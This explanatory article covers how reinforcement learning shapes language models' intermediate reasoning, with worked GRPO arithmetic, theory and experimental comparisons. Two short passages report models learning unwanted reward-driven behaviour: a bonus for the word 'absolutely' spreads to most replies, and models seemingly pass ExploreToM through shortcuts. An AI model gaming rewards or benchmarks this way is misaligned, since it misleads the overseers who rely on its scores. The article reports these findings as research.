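# Constraining or Leaving Free the Intermediate Reasoning of Language Models Trained with Reinforcement Learning

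## What is intermediate reasoning, and how does reinforcement learning shape it?

Intermediate reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model produces before its answer or action. The model generates this text as it does any other, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reasoning may include arithmetic, a plan, or a false start and its correction. Developers use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, to make the reasoning more useful. They can reward only the result and leave the reasoning free, or they can also steer the reasoning by supplying examples, grading its steps, capping its length or regulating its wording. Researchers disagree about how much of this steering helps.

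Writing out intermediate steps can change a model's answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the same model received one problem with two prompts. The problem asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt included an earlier question with only its answer, the model replied 27. When the prompt also showed the working for that earlier question, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

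Intermediate reasoning can matter because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by defining the state at each step as the question plus everything the model has written so far. The model picks the next token based on that state, the token is added to the state, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or runs out of its token budget. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", it has only a one-step sum left to do, whereas without that line it would have to go straight from the question to the final number.

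The position and content of the reasoning both matter. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, give its reasoning after the answer, its accuracy on maths word problems fell to about the level it reached with no reasoning. The model did no better when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra tokens without any content. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the theoretical basis of the improvement from reasoning as an open question.

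In 2022, the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Training has since allowed smaller models to benefit too. Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning for 27 hours on eight graphics processors to a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data already included a good deal of mathematics. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 16.7% to 43.3%.

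### Three stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-token training on a curated set of prompts and good responses. If those responses contain worked reasoning, the model learns to imitate it. When this happens just before reinforcement learning, developers call it a cold start.

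In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that matters most here, the score comes from an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer with a known one or running tests on a program it wrote.

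Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all use the same kind of update, which adjusts a token's log-probability in proportion to a coefficient. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient is 1 for every token, whatever its quality. In reinforcement learning, it depends on the outcome of the attempt and can be negative, so training can make a piece of text less likely as well as more likely.

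### One update, step by step

The usual way to set that coefficient for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), normally needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that longer reasoning makes this prediction harder, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares attempts at the same question with one another.

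An update begins with the model writing a group of $G$ attempts at one question. A checker then scores each final answer; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the common version, 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for anything else. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

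$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model attempts the apple problem four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct attempt and 0.0625 for each of the other three. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
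|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 27 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 49 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in the first attempt, each in the context where it occurred, and lowers the probability of every token in the other three. (The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Software that divides the squared deviations by three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.)

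Two mechanisms keep the update small. The first compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and removes the incentive to push the ratio further once it leaves a set range around 1. The second penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The developers of two later reasoning models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, removed this penalty, according to Wang and colleagues.

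The formula gives a rare success a large advantage. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question for its R1 models. If one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about 3.87, against −0.26 for each failure. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Training therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

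Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It multiplies the deviations by about 4.1 when one attempt in 16 succeeds, but only by 2 when half do. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that hard questions with a few correct attempts then count for less, and those may be the very questions the model can learn from.

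### Who gets the credit

GRPO in this form uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or the final state of the task. It computes one advantage for each attempt and assigns it to every token in that attempt. If the correct attempt had contained the sentence "apples keep well in a cool room", that sentence would have received 1.73, the same as "23 − 20 = 3". The attempt that answered 3 presumably did the subtraction correctly and then forgot the six new apples, but its correct step still gets −0.58, like the rest of the attempt.

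Some of this cancels out. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a remark that appeared in all four attempts would gain about as much as it lost. Useful steps appear more often in correct attempts, so over many samples they gain more than they lose. But this holds only on average, and any single update can still reinforce useless steps or discourage useful ones.

A hand check of LaMDA's reasoning by Wei and colleagues suggests how crudely an outcome reward assigns credit. Of 50 chains with a correct final answer, two had reached it by coincidence. Of 50 with a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a calculator error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. These chains came from prompting alone, without reinforcement learning, but an outcome reward would have given full credit to the two coincidental successes and penalized every line of the near misses.

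The alternative is a process reward, which scores individual steps. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a separate model grades each step, the grades go through the same normalisation, and a token's advantage is the sum of the grades from its own step onwards. If an attempt's three steps have normalised grades of 1, −0.5 and 1, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 1.5, those in the second 0.5 and those in the third 1. Credit now varies between steps, but the bad middle step still gets a positive advantage because a good step follows it. The method also needs a grader that can tell good steps from bad ones, and experiments have to show whether the finer signal is worth that extra work.

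### Where developers can intervene

Step grades are one of six places where a developer can take hold of the reasoning.

1. Whether the model reasons at all. A prompt can demand reasoning before the answer, or forbid it. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models have a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and Wang and colleagues describe a training stage whose purpose is to let the model switch between them.
2. The starting examples. Developers can begin reinforcement learning from a base model or give it a cold start first, and in the second case they decide whose reasoning it imitates.
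3. Step rewards. They can grade the steps as well as the result.
4. Length. They can set a hard token limit, or add a length penalty, a term that lowers the score of longer reasoning.
5. Form. They can prescribe a layout or a procedure, from a pair of tags around the reasoning to a fixed sequence of steps.
6. Wording. For DeepSeek-R1 the developers added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language, because an earlier model had mixed English and Chinese.

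A reward can also shape the reasoning even when no one is trying to prescribe it. When DeepSeek's researchers trained R1 to be harmless, they scored the whole response, including the reasoning. For helpfulness, they scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

Minimal intervention means rewarding results and specifying little more than where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. Structured intervention steers the reasoning itself through any of the last five items on the list. Most real systems mix the two. For example, the final DeepSeek-R1 had a cold start, a token limit, a rule about tags and a reward for consistent language, but its developers did not grade the individual reasoning steps.

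### Why "free" is a matter of degree

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of minimal intervention. It went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and its developers say the reward put no constraints on the reasoning process. Even so, much was already in place before the first reinforcement learning update.

The base model showed some reasoning behaviors before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code, which exposed the base model to many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues gave the same base model 500 competition problems and found that it already wrote "wait", "Aha" and "verify the problem", self-checking phrases that observers had attributed to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made these phrases more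 frequent but did not introduce them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared this kind of training across several open models and found that patterns differed between models, and that training failed when the problems were too far beyond what the base model could reach through its own exploration.

The prompt also shapes the reasoning, sometimes strongly. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning. With the same weights, the model averaged 38.2% when given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's own template (a short instruction to reason step by step), and 0.0% with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template (which describes an assistant that thinks first and then answers). DeepSeek's and Meta's base models, by contrast, answered questions more readily with a suitable template than without one. Reinforcement learning can recover the performance lost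 to a poorly matched template, so these gaps are more informative about the start of training than its end. Still, the template shapes the attempts that reinforcement learning selects from early in training.

Developers can also influence the length of reasoning without meaning to. The original GRPO objective divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong attempt of 100 tokens with an advantage of −0.58 is penalized by 0.0058 per token, and a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens with the same advantage by a tenth of that. Liu and colleagues argue that this favors long wrong answers over short ones, and that it may explain part of the growth in reasoning length during training, which many had read as a sign of deeper thought. Their variant removes the division, and wrong answers stop growing ever longer. PPO may have the opposite effect, since DeepSeek's researchers suspect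 that its usual penalty for drift, which adds up token by token, discourages long responses.

The token limit restricts reasoning more bluntly. For the first 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero could write at most 32,768 tokens per attempt. The developers then doubled the limit to 65,536, and response length and accuracy both jumped at that step. The earlier limit had been holding the reasoning back, even though the reward included no length penalty.

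## Why could reasoning first make a skill easier to learn?

A model may fail to answer a hard question without reasoning first for two reasons. The network may be unable to do enough computation before it has to produce the answer, or the right weights may make the computation possible but training has no practical way to find them. Written reasoning could help with either problem. Theorists have studied both, mostly using toy tasks and small networks, because they can prove results about them.

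### More computation than one pass allows

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that send their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. A model with 40 layers does 40 layers of work in sequence before it writes a token, however hard the question is. A longer question gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers. Writing a token and reading it back adds sequential work, because the whole stack runs again with an intermediate result in the input.

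Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this precise using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple AND, OR and NOT gates. They proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ steps can compute anything a circuit of $T$ gates can. At each step in their construction, the model looks up one gate's two inputs in the text so far, works out the gate's output, and writes it as the next token. Without written steps, a fixed-depth transformer that stores its numbers at fixed precision can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can. This also explains why a row of dots did not help LaMDA in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The dots took up positions but carried no result from one pass to the next.

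*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but adds a good deal if it grows in proportion to the input length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand.

The standard toy example is parity, which is 1 if a string of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, the running parity is 1 1 0 1 1 0, and the last entry is the answer. Each entry depends only on the entry before it and the next bit of the string, so there are only four cases to learn. For a 50-bit string, a model that writes out the running parity makes 50 predictions that each depend on two bits, instead of one that depends on all 50.

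However, parity is a weak example of a task that one pass cannot do, because the result depends on numerical precision. At fixed precision, one pass fails once the string is long enough. But if the precision can grow slowly with the string's length, a shallow transformer can average the bits to count the ones and then check whether the count is odd.

Tasks in which order matters provide stronger evidence. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects, which is like tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20%, the rate for guessing a number from 1 to 5. A chain also gives the model more training labels, so the researchers ran a control in which the model had to predict the running results but could not read them back. With these extra labels, shallow models did well at moderate lengths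 on addition modulo 7, where order does not matter, but only the models that wrote the chain succeeded on the permutations.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) study what a trained model can do without its chain of reasoning. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. They prove that replacing the chain with something unrelated to its content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, keeps accuracy at or below this ceiling, however the model was trained. Their main test task is to multiply $n$ elements of $A_5$, a group of 60 permutations of five objects. For long inputs, the ceiling on this task is 1 in 60, no better than guessing, assuming a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

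Their small transformers behaved as the theory predicts:

- With a chain, they solved every length up to 128 elements. When the researchers replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against 1.67% for guessing.
- Models that had also gone through reinforcement learning on the final answer scored 71% to 80% with their chains at 32 elements, and again fell to chance without them.
- Models trained without a chain could follow the product for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.
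- Models that wrote only every second or every fourth running product, or fewer, stayed at chance.

The evidence from large models is harder to interpret. He et al. gave Qwen3 models the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. After four rotations, the 32-billion-parameter model named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time when it could reason, and no model got above 3% without reasoning. But without reasoning, the models did just as badly on two related groups for which one pass is enough in principle. And a four-layer network trained from scratch could follow about 30 elements, so a much larger model is unlikely to fail at four for lack of depth. More likely, these models had never learned to do the task in one pass.

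The same doubt applies to mathematics benchmarks. Erasing the chain of thought lowered the scores of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME by 82 points. Nobody knows the ceiling of either benchmark. These models had also learned to answer after reasoning, so their scores without it do not show what a model trained to answer directly could reach.

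### Possible in principle, but hard to find

One of the groups in the *Ceiling of a Task* experiments shows the second obstacle. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply the group's elements perfectly, so the ceiling is 100%. Small transformers trained without a chain reached only 25% at 128 elements, because training did not find that circuit.

Parity is hard to learn because training works by small improvements, and a nearly correct rule for parity is no better than guessing. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so a rule that uses 49 of 50 random bits correctly does no better than a coin toss. With the tally, each step is a small problem, and getting one step right already improves the model's predictions. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) builds its analysis on this. The model generates the intermediate parities one after another and at each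 step has to learn only which earlier positions to combine.

Other tasks are hard to learn because there are so many possible answers. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as picking one option out of $N$. Under assumptions about how smoothly a trained network's predictions vary, they argue that the error grows as $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways in which the model's internal representation of its input can vary. A chain replaces the one big choice with a series of smaller ones. If step $k$ has $m_k$ options and every path leads to a different answer, the options multiply to $N$ but the errors only add up:

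$$E_{\text{direct}} \propto \prod_k m_k^{2/d} = N^{2/d}, \qquad E_{\text{chain}} \propto \sum_k m_k^{2/d}$$

Take $N = 4{,}096$ and $d = 4$, so that the error of each choice grows with the square root of its options.

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

For a given $N$, the sum is smallest when every step has the same number of options, $e^{d/2}$, which is about 7.4 here. The formula also implies that a chain can be too long, because splitting a choice into more steps can increase the error. With only four possible answers, choosing directly gives a relative error of 2, while two yes-or-no steps give 2.8.

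Nadgir and colleagues trained transformers on artificial tasks with a tree structure and found the lowest error when every level of the tree had the same number of branches. They also measured how uncertain Qwen3-32B was about its next token. It was about ten times less uncertain along correct written solutions to school maths problems than on ordinary Wikipedia text, but about as uncertain as on Wikipedia when it had to give the answer straight away. This fits the theory, though a model can be confident and still be wrong.

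The argument has gaps. It compares upper bounds on the error, not the errors themselves. It assumes that the model already knows which next steps are plausible and only has to choose among them. It also assumes that similar inputs mostly have the same answer, an assumption that parity violates as badly as any task can. Parity has only two possible answers, so by this formula a 50-step tally should make parity harder to learn. The argument addresses the difficulty of having many possible answers, which is separate from the difficulty of carrying out a long sequence of dependent steps.

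### How reward makes rare solutions common

All of this assumes that the model produces useful reasoning. An outcome reward scores only the final result, so we still need to explain why training would move the model toward producing such reasoning.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) guess that the internet contains full worked solutions to most kinds of problem, but that bare answers are far more common. They imitate this with parity, mixing long training examples, which write out the running tally, with short ones that give only the final bit. A small transformer pretrained on this mixture learns the long format quickly and accurately, but it never learns the short format and guesses the answer there. It also uses the long format about as often as it appears in the training data, so if a quarter of the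 examples are long, about a quarter of its attempts are long.

Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts are long and always right, and 90% are short and right half the time. Out of 100 attempts, 10 are long and correct, 45 are short and correct, and 45 are short and wrong. If the model trains only on the 55 correct attempts, 18% of its training examples are long. If it then reproduces that proportion, 18% of its next attempts will be long. Each round doubles the odds of a long attempt.

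| Round | Odds, long to short | Long attempts | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% | 59% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% | 74% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 82% |

In general, a share $p$ of long attempts becomes $2p/(1+p)$. The reward does not depend on length, but long attempts become more common because they are correct more often. The model therefore improves at parity even though its guesses are no more accurate than before.

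GRPO also reinforces long attempts more than short ones, although it penalizes failures instead of discarding them. At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.55. A long attempt always scores 0.45 above that average, while short attempts score 0.05 below it on average because their successes and failures nearly cancel out.

The change is abrupt under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Every long attempt starts with the first bit, because that is the first entry of the tally, and so do half of the short guesses. The first bit is therefore the most likely first token. The model then either stops, with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$, or continues the tally, with probability $2p/(1+p)$. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping once $p$ passes one third. In the table, this happens between rounds 2 and 3, when the accuracy of greedy decoding would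 jump from 50% to 100%.

Their experiments show this jump. They trained a four-layer transformer on strings of 50 bits, with a quarter of the examples long. After 50,000 steps of pretraining alone, or almost 13 million examples, the model was still guessing under greedy decoding. When they instead switched to reinforcement learning after 20,000 steps, it reached 100% accuracy within a few updates, and its answers grew from 1 token to 50. GRPO with a reward for the final bit alone was enough. But if reinforcement learning began too early, the answers could grow longer without becoming correct, presumably because the model had not yet learned to keep the tally reliably.

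Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simpler case than the experiments. The proof uses a series of linear predictors instead of a transformer, and training keeps correct attempts and imitates them, as in the table. The reward checks the whole tally, not just the final bit, so the theorem does not strictly cover outcome rewards. In this case, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as long solutions become rarer. By the doubling rule, long solutions that start as one in a thousand attempts pass one third after 9 rounds, and those that start as one in a million do so after 19. However, each round needs more attempts to include any long solutions when they are rarer.

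The researchers found similar behavior on less artificial tasks. Accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers rose from about 0% to 100%. A guess is almost never right on this task, so the reward separates long attempts from short ones even more sharply than with parity. They also fine-tuned Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with only 5% of the examples including the working. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap, and the model then kept improving, with solutions that no longer resembled those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that it was drawing on its pretraining by then. The doubling rule does not describe this later phase, which may be the more important one for a large model. The analysis also does not cover worked solutions that contain mistakes,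 as many on the internet do.

### When there are no solutions to copy

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the model has seen long solutions. The model receives the links of two separate chains, in any order, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the end of that chain. It may write down other points first, but the reward depends only on the final one.

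Many strategies earn full reward here, including one that moves back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still converges on the direct strategy, which follows the chain one link at a time. For this to happen, the model needs only a small initial tendency in the right direction.

If enough training problems start near the end of a chain, the model learns the method in a reasonable time and can then follow chains longer than any it trained on. If almost none do, its behavior barely changes even after exponentially long training. A plausible explanation is that a single good step decides the reward when one link remains but barely affects it when a hundred remain. GRPO has the same problem with questions the model always fails.

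The proof covers a one-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism, on a task with only one kind of useful step. The researchers report that experiments with Qwen models on mathematics agree with it. In mathematics, however, the model does not receive a list of permitted steps, and the theorem does not cover how a model acquires its first useful tendency.

### When training will choose to think

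Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask this question without reference to language in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent is in some state, takes an action, may receive a reward and moves to a new state. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards worth less. "Model-free" means the agent learns from the results of its actions, without predicting how the world will respond to them.

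A thought MDP adds thought states and thought actions to an ordinary MDP. A thought state is an internal condition that affects which action the agent takes. A thought action changes the thought state without earning a reward or changing the outside world. In a language model, the thought state is the reasoning written so far, and a thought action is one more token of reasoning. Text that counts toward the answer is part of the outside world.

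Hanna and Corrado first prove that the best possible agent never thinks. If it eventually takes the right action anyway, thinking only delays the reward, so taking that action immediately is better. Thinking pays only while the agent is still imperfect. Write $s$ for the state of the world, $\tau$ for the current thought state and $\tau'$ for the one that a thought would lead to. An update that looks for the best next move chooses the thought when

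$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > q(s, \tau, a) \quad \text{for every outside action } a$$

where $v$ is the reward the agent can expect if it carries on from $\tau'$ as it now behaves, and $q$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ straight away. Say $\gamma$ is 0.9, the best immediate action is worth 0.2, and the agent would expect 0.8 after the thought. The thought is then worth 0.72, and training selects it. If practice raises the value of acting directly to 0.75, training drops the thought again.

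An agent in a corridor of ten positions illustrates this. It walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks straight to the goal when it is close, and after ten it never thinks.

The proof that the best agent never thinks assumes that the agent can store the right action for every situation. A transformer cannot do that for the permutation tasks above if the complexity conjecture holds. Thinking could therefore be a temporary aid for skills that need only one pass, but a model would have to keep reasoning, however long it trained, on tasks that need many dependent steps. Hanna and Corrado leave the case of agents with limited capacity to later work.

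The condition also explains why the starting point matters so much. Thinking helps only if the agent already behaves better in some thought states than in others. To check that language models meet this requirement, the researchers asked 11 open models to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 7% without reasoning, and from 28.5% to 96% with the partial sums written out. Because the researchers supplied the correct partial sums, the test shows that good reasoning would help these models, but not that they would have written it themselves.

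Their gridworld experiment tests the whole process, with an agent that has to find the useful thoughts by itself. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can also output the letters A, B and C, which have no effect on the grid. In pretraining, it imitated a player who announced A before heading for the lower right corner and B before heading for the upper left, and who switched between them at random. Reinforcement learning then set a new task, to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing it and nothing otherwise. The researchers compared four agents:

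| Agent | Pretraining | Can output letters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-Think | Yes | Yes | Learned much the fastest |
| Pretrained-NoThink | Yes | No | Began to learn, but needed many more rounds |
| Scratch-Think | No | Yes | Did not learn |
| Scratch-NoThink | No | No | Did not learn |

The successful agent output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left, though nobody had shown it that sequence. Letters made up about 30% of its actions at first and later settled at about 15%, which is roughly two letters in a 14-step route, as many as the route needs. The same letters triggered nothing in the agent without pretraining, so they were useless to it.

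The researchers were surprised that Pretrained-NoThink learned at all. They found that ordinary moves could serve the same purpose as the letters. After two or three steps down in a row, the agent tended to continue toward the lower right corner, as it had in pretraining. Its actions worked as a crude form of thought, though one that was harder to discover than a single letter. The experiment used a small grid and two ready-made skills, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about language models. But the result does suggest that forbidding a model to reason may slow its learning without preventing it, because the model can still use its visible actions to steer itself.

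## What happens when models are trained without reasoning first?

In Hanna and Corrado's gridworld, the agent that could not output letters still began to learn the task, but much more slowly. Researchers have run similar comparisons on language models by giving two copies of a model the same kind of reinforcement learning and letting only one reason before it answers. Reasoning first has raised scores on questions about other people's beliefs and in general chat, but has lowered them on tasks such as finding an object in a picture. The comparisons also differ in what the other copy may write. If its answer is unrestricted, it can do its reasoning there.

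### Questions about other people's beliefs

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. In one story, Sophie and Frank find an onion in a box, Sophie leaves, and Frank moves the onion. The model has to say whether, from Sophie's perspective, the onion is still in its original place. The answer is yes, because she did not see the move. Harder, second-order questions are about what one character thinks another believes.

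Both copies learned through GRPO, with eight attempts at each question. The reasoning copy had to put its reasoning and its answer in separate tags, and it earned one point for doing so and another for a correct answer. The other copy was told to give a short phrase or an option letter "directly without anything else", and it earned a point only for a correct answer. A third copy learned from the answers alone through supervised fine-tuning.

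| Model and benchmark | Before training | Supervised, answers only | RL without reasoning | RL with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, OpenToM (stories) | 40.6% | 77.4% | 60.1% | 83.0% |
| 7B, OpenToM (stories) | 46.4% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 89.1% |
| 7B, ToMATO (conversations) | 67.5% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |

Reasoning scored higher each time, but the last two columns overstate how much it adds. The supervised copy also answers without reasoning, and it beat the no-reasoning reinforcement learning copy in every row. So these models can give better direct answers than they did after reinforcement learning without reasoning. Measured against the supervised copy, reasoning adds 2 to 6 points, rather than the 3 to 23 it adds over the no-reasoning reinforcement learning copy.

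More than half of the 7B gap on OpenToM comes from one category, which asks whether a character's attitude is positive, neutral or negative. Reinforcement learning without reasoning left accuracy there unchanged at 36%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 65% and reinforcement learning with reasoning raised it to 76%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that theory-of-mind questions involve logical turns that a model struggles to follow without writing them out. That can't be the whole explanation, given how well the supervised model did. Too little variety in the sampled answers may also have contributed. A model that must answer in one word may well give the same wrong word all eight times, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Reasoning gives the model more ways to reach a different answer.

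The reasoning did contain something useful. The researchers took the text that the trained 7B model had written, removed the final answer, and gave the rest to the untrained model along with the question. The untrained model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. (Some of that text probably made the answer obvious, so the test says more about whether the reasoning was relevant than about how much work it left to do.)

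On another benchmark, ExploreToM, the order reversed, with the 7B model scoring 96.1% without reasoning and 94.3% with it. But two crude rules together answer 87% of ExploreToM correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. When the question asks for a room, as 58% do, naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time. The rest ask about containers, and naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Both trained copies of the model seem to have learned similar shortcuts, because they scored 34% and 35% on a different theory-of-mind benchmark, where the untrained model scored 44%.

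### General chat

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 7,500 real user requests. Requests for a meal plan or an essay outline have no answer key, so a reward model trained on human preferences provided the score. One copy wrote a plan in a separate block before replying. The reward model scored only the reply. When it scored the plan too, one Llama model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

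The other copy had no planning block, but it could write anything in its reply. Most of the models had a cold start on examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The copy without a planning block got the same examples with the plans deleted. The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks. One of them is scored from −100 to 100, so the average can be negative.

| Starting model | Before RL, no plan | Before RL, plan | After RL, no plan | After RL, plan |
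|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, cold start | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen base, cold start | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama Instruct, cold start | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen Instruct, cold start | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama base, no cold start | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen base, no cold start | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

The planning copy finished ahead in all six cases. In the first two rows, however, it was already ahead before reinforcement learning and its lead shrank during training, so its final lead there came from the cold start. The last two rows are the cleanest test because neither copy had seen any examples and the two started about level. The planning copy ended more than five points ahead.

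Language models scored these benchmarks, and their judgments may differ from those of human readers. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore ranked replies to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one. They preferred the planning copy of the cold-started Llama base model to its counterpart on 31 of the 50. This agrees with the benchmark results, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

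Planning before answering does not help much if a model has not learned to plan. When the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was told to plan first, without being trained to do so, its average score on two chat benchmarks and a creative writing test fell from 39.2 to 20.7.

Planning also made the model learn an unwanted habit faster. In a separate experiment, replies containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus reward. After 70 training steps, 96% of the planning copy's replies contained the word, compared with 19% of the other copy's. By step 100, about 95% of both copies' replies did.

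The lead disappeared in mathematics. On MATH-500, the planning copy scored 0.6 points higher than the copy without a plan for one of the four cold-started models and between 0.6 and 5.4 points lower for the other three. The copy without a plan was still free to work through the problem in its reply, and presumably did, so these scores do not show that reasoning is unhelpful in mathematics.

### Finding and counting objects

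*Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models that take images as well as text. It used the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL for three tasks: drawing a box around the object a phrase describes, reading the text on a page, and counting objects. For a fourth task, finding and labelling every object in a picture, it used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

The model received one reward for how close its answer came to the truth, such as how much its box overlapped the correct one, and another for using the right format. One version reasoned explicitly during both training and testing, and the other did not reason explicitly in either. Each benchmark below has its own measure, with a maximum of 100.

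| Task | Before RL | RL with reasoning | RL without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a described object (RefCOCO) | 86.8 | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| Reading a page (PageOCR) | 94.4 | 77.3 | 95.7 |
| Counting (PixMo-Count, test set) | 50.5 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Detecting all objects (COCO 2017) | 16.1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |

On the first two tasks, training with reasoning left the model worse than it was before training, when it was already good at them and had little to gain. On page reading, the token limit may have made the result worse, because responses in training were limited to 2,048 tokens, which had to fit both the reasoning and a full page of text. On counting and detection, both versions improved a great deal, and the one trained with reasoning scored only two or three points lower.

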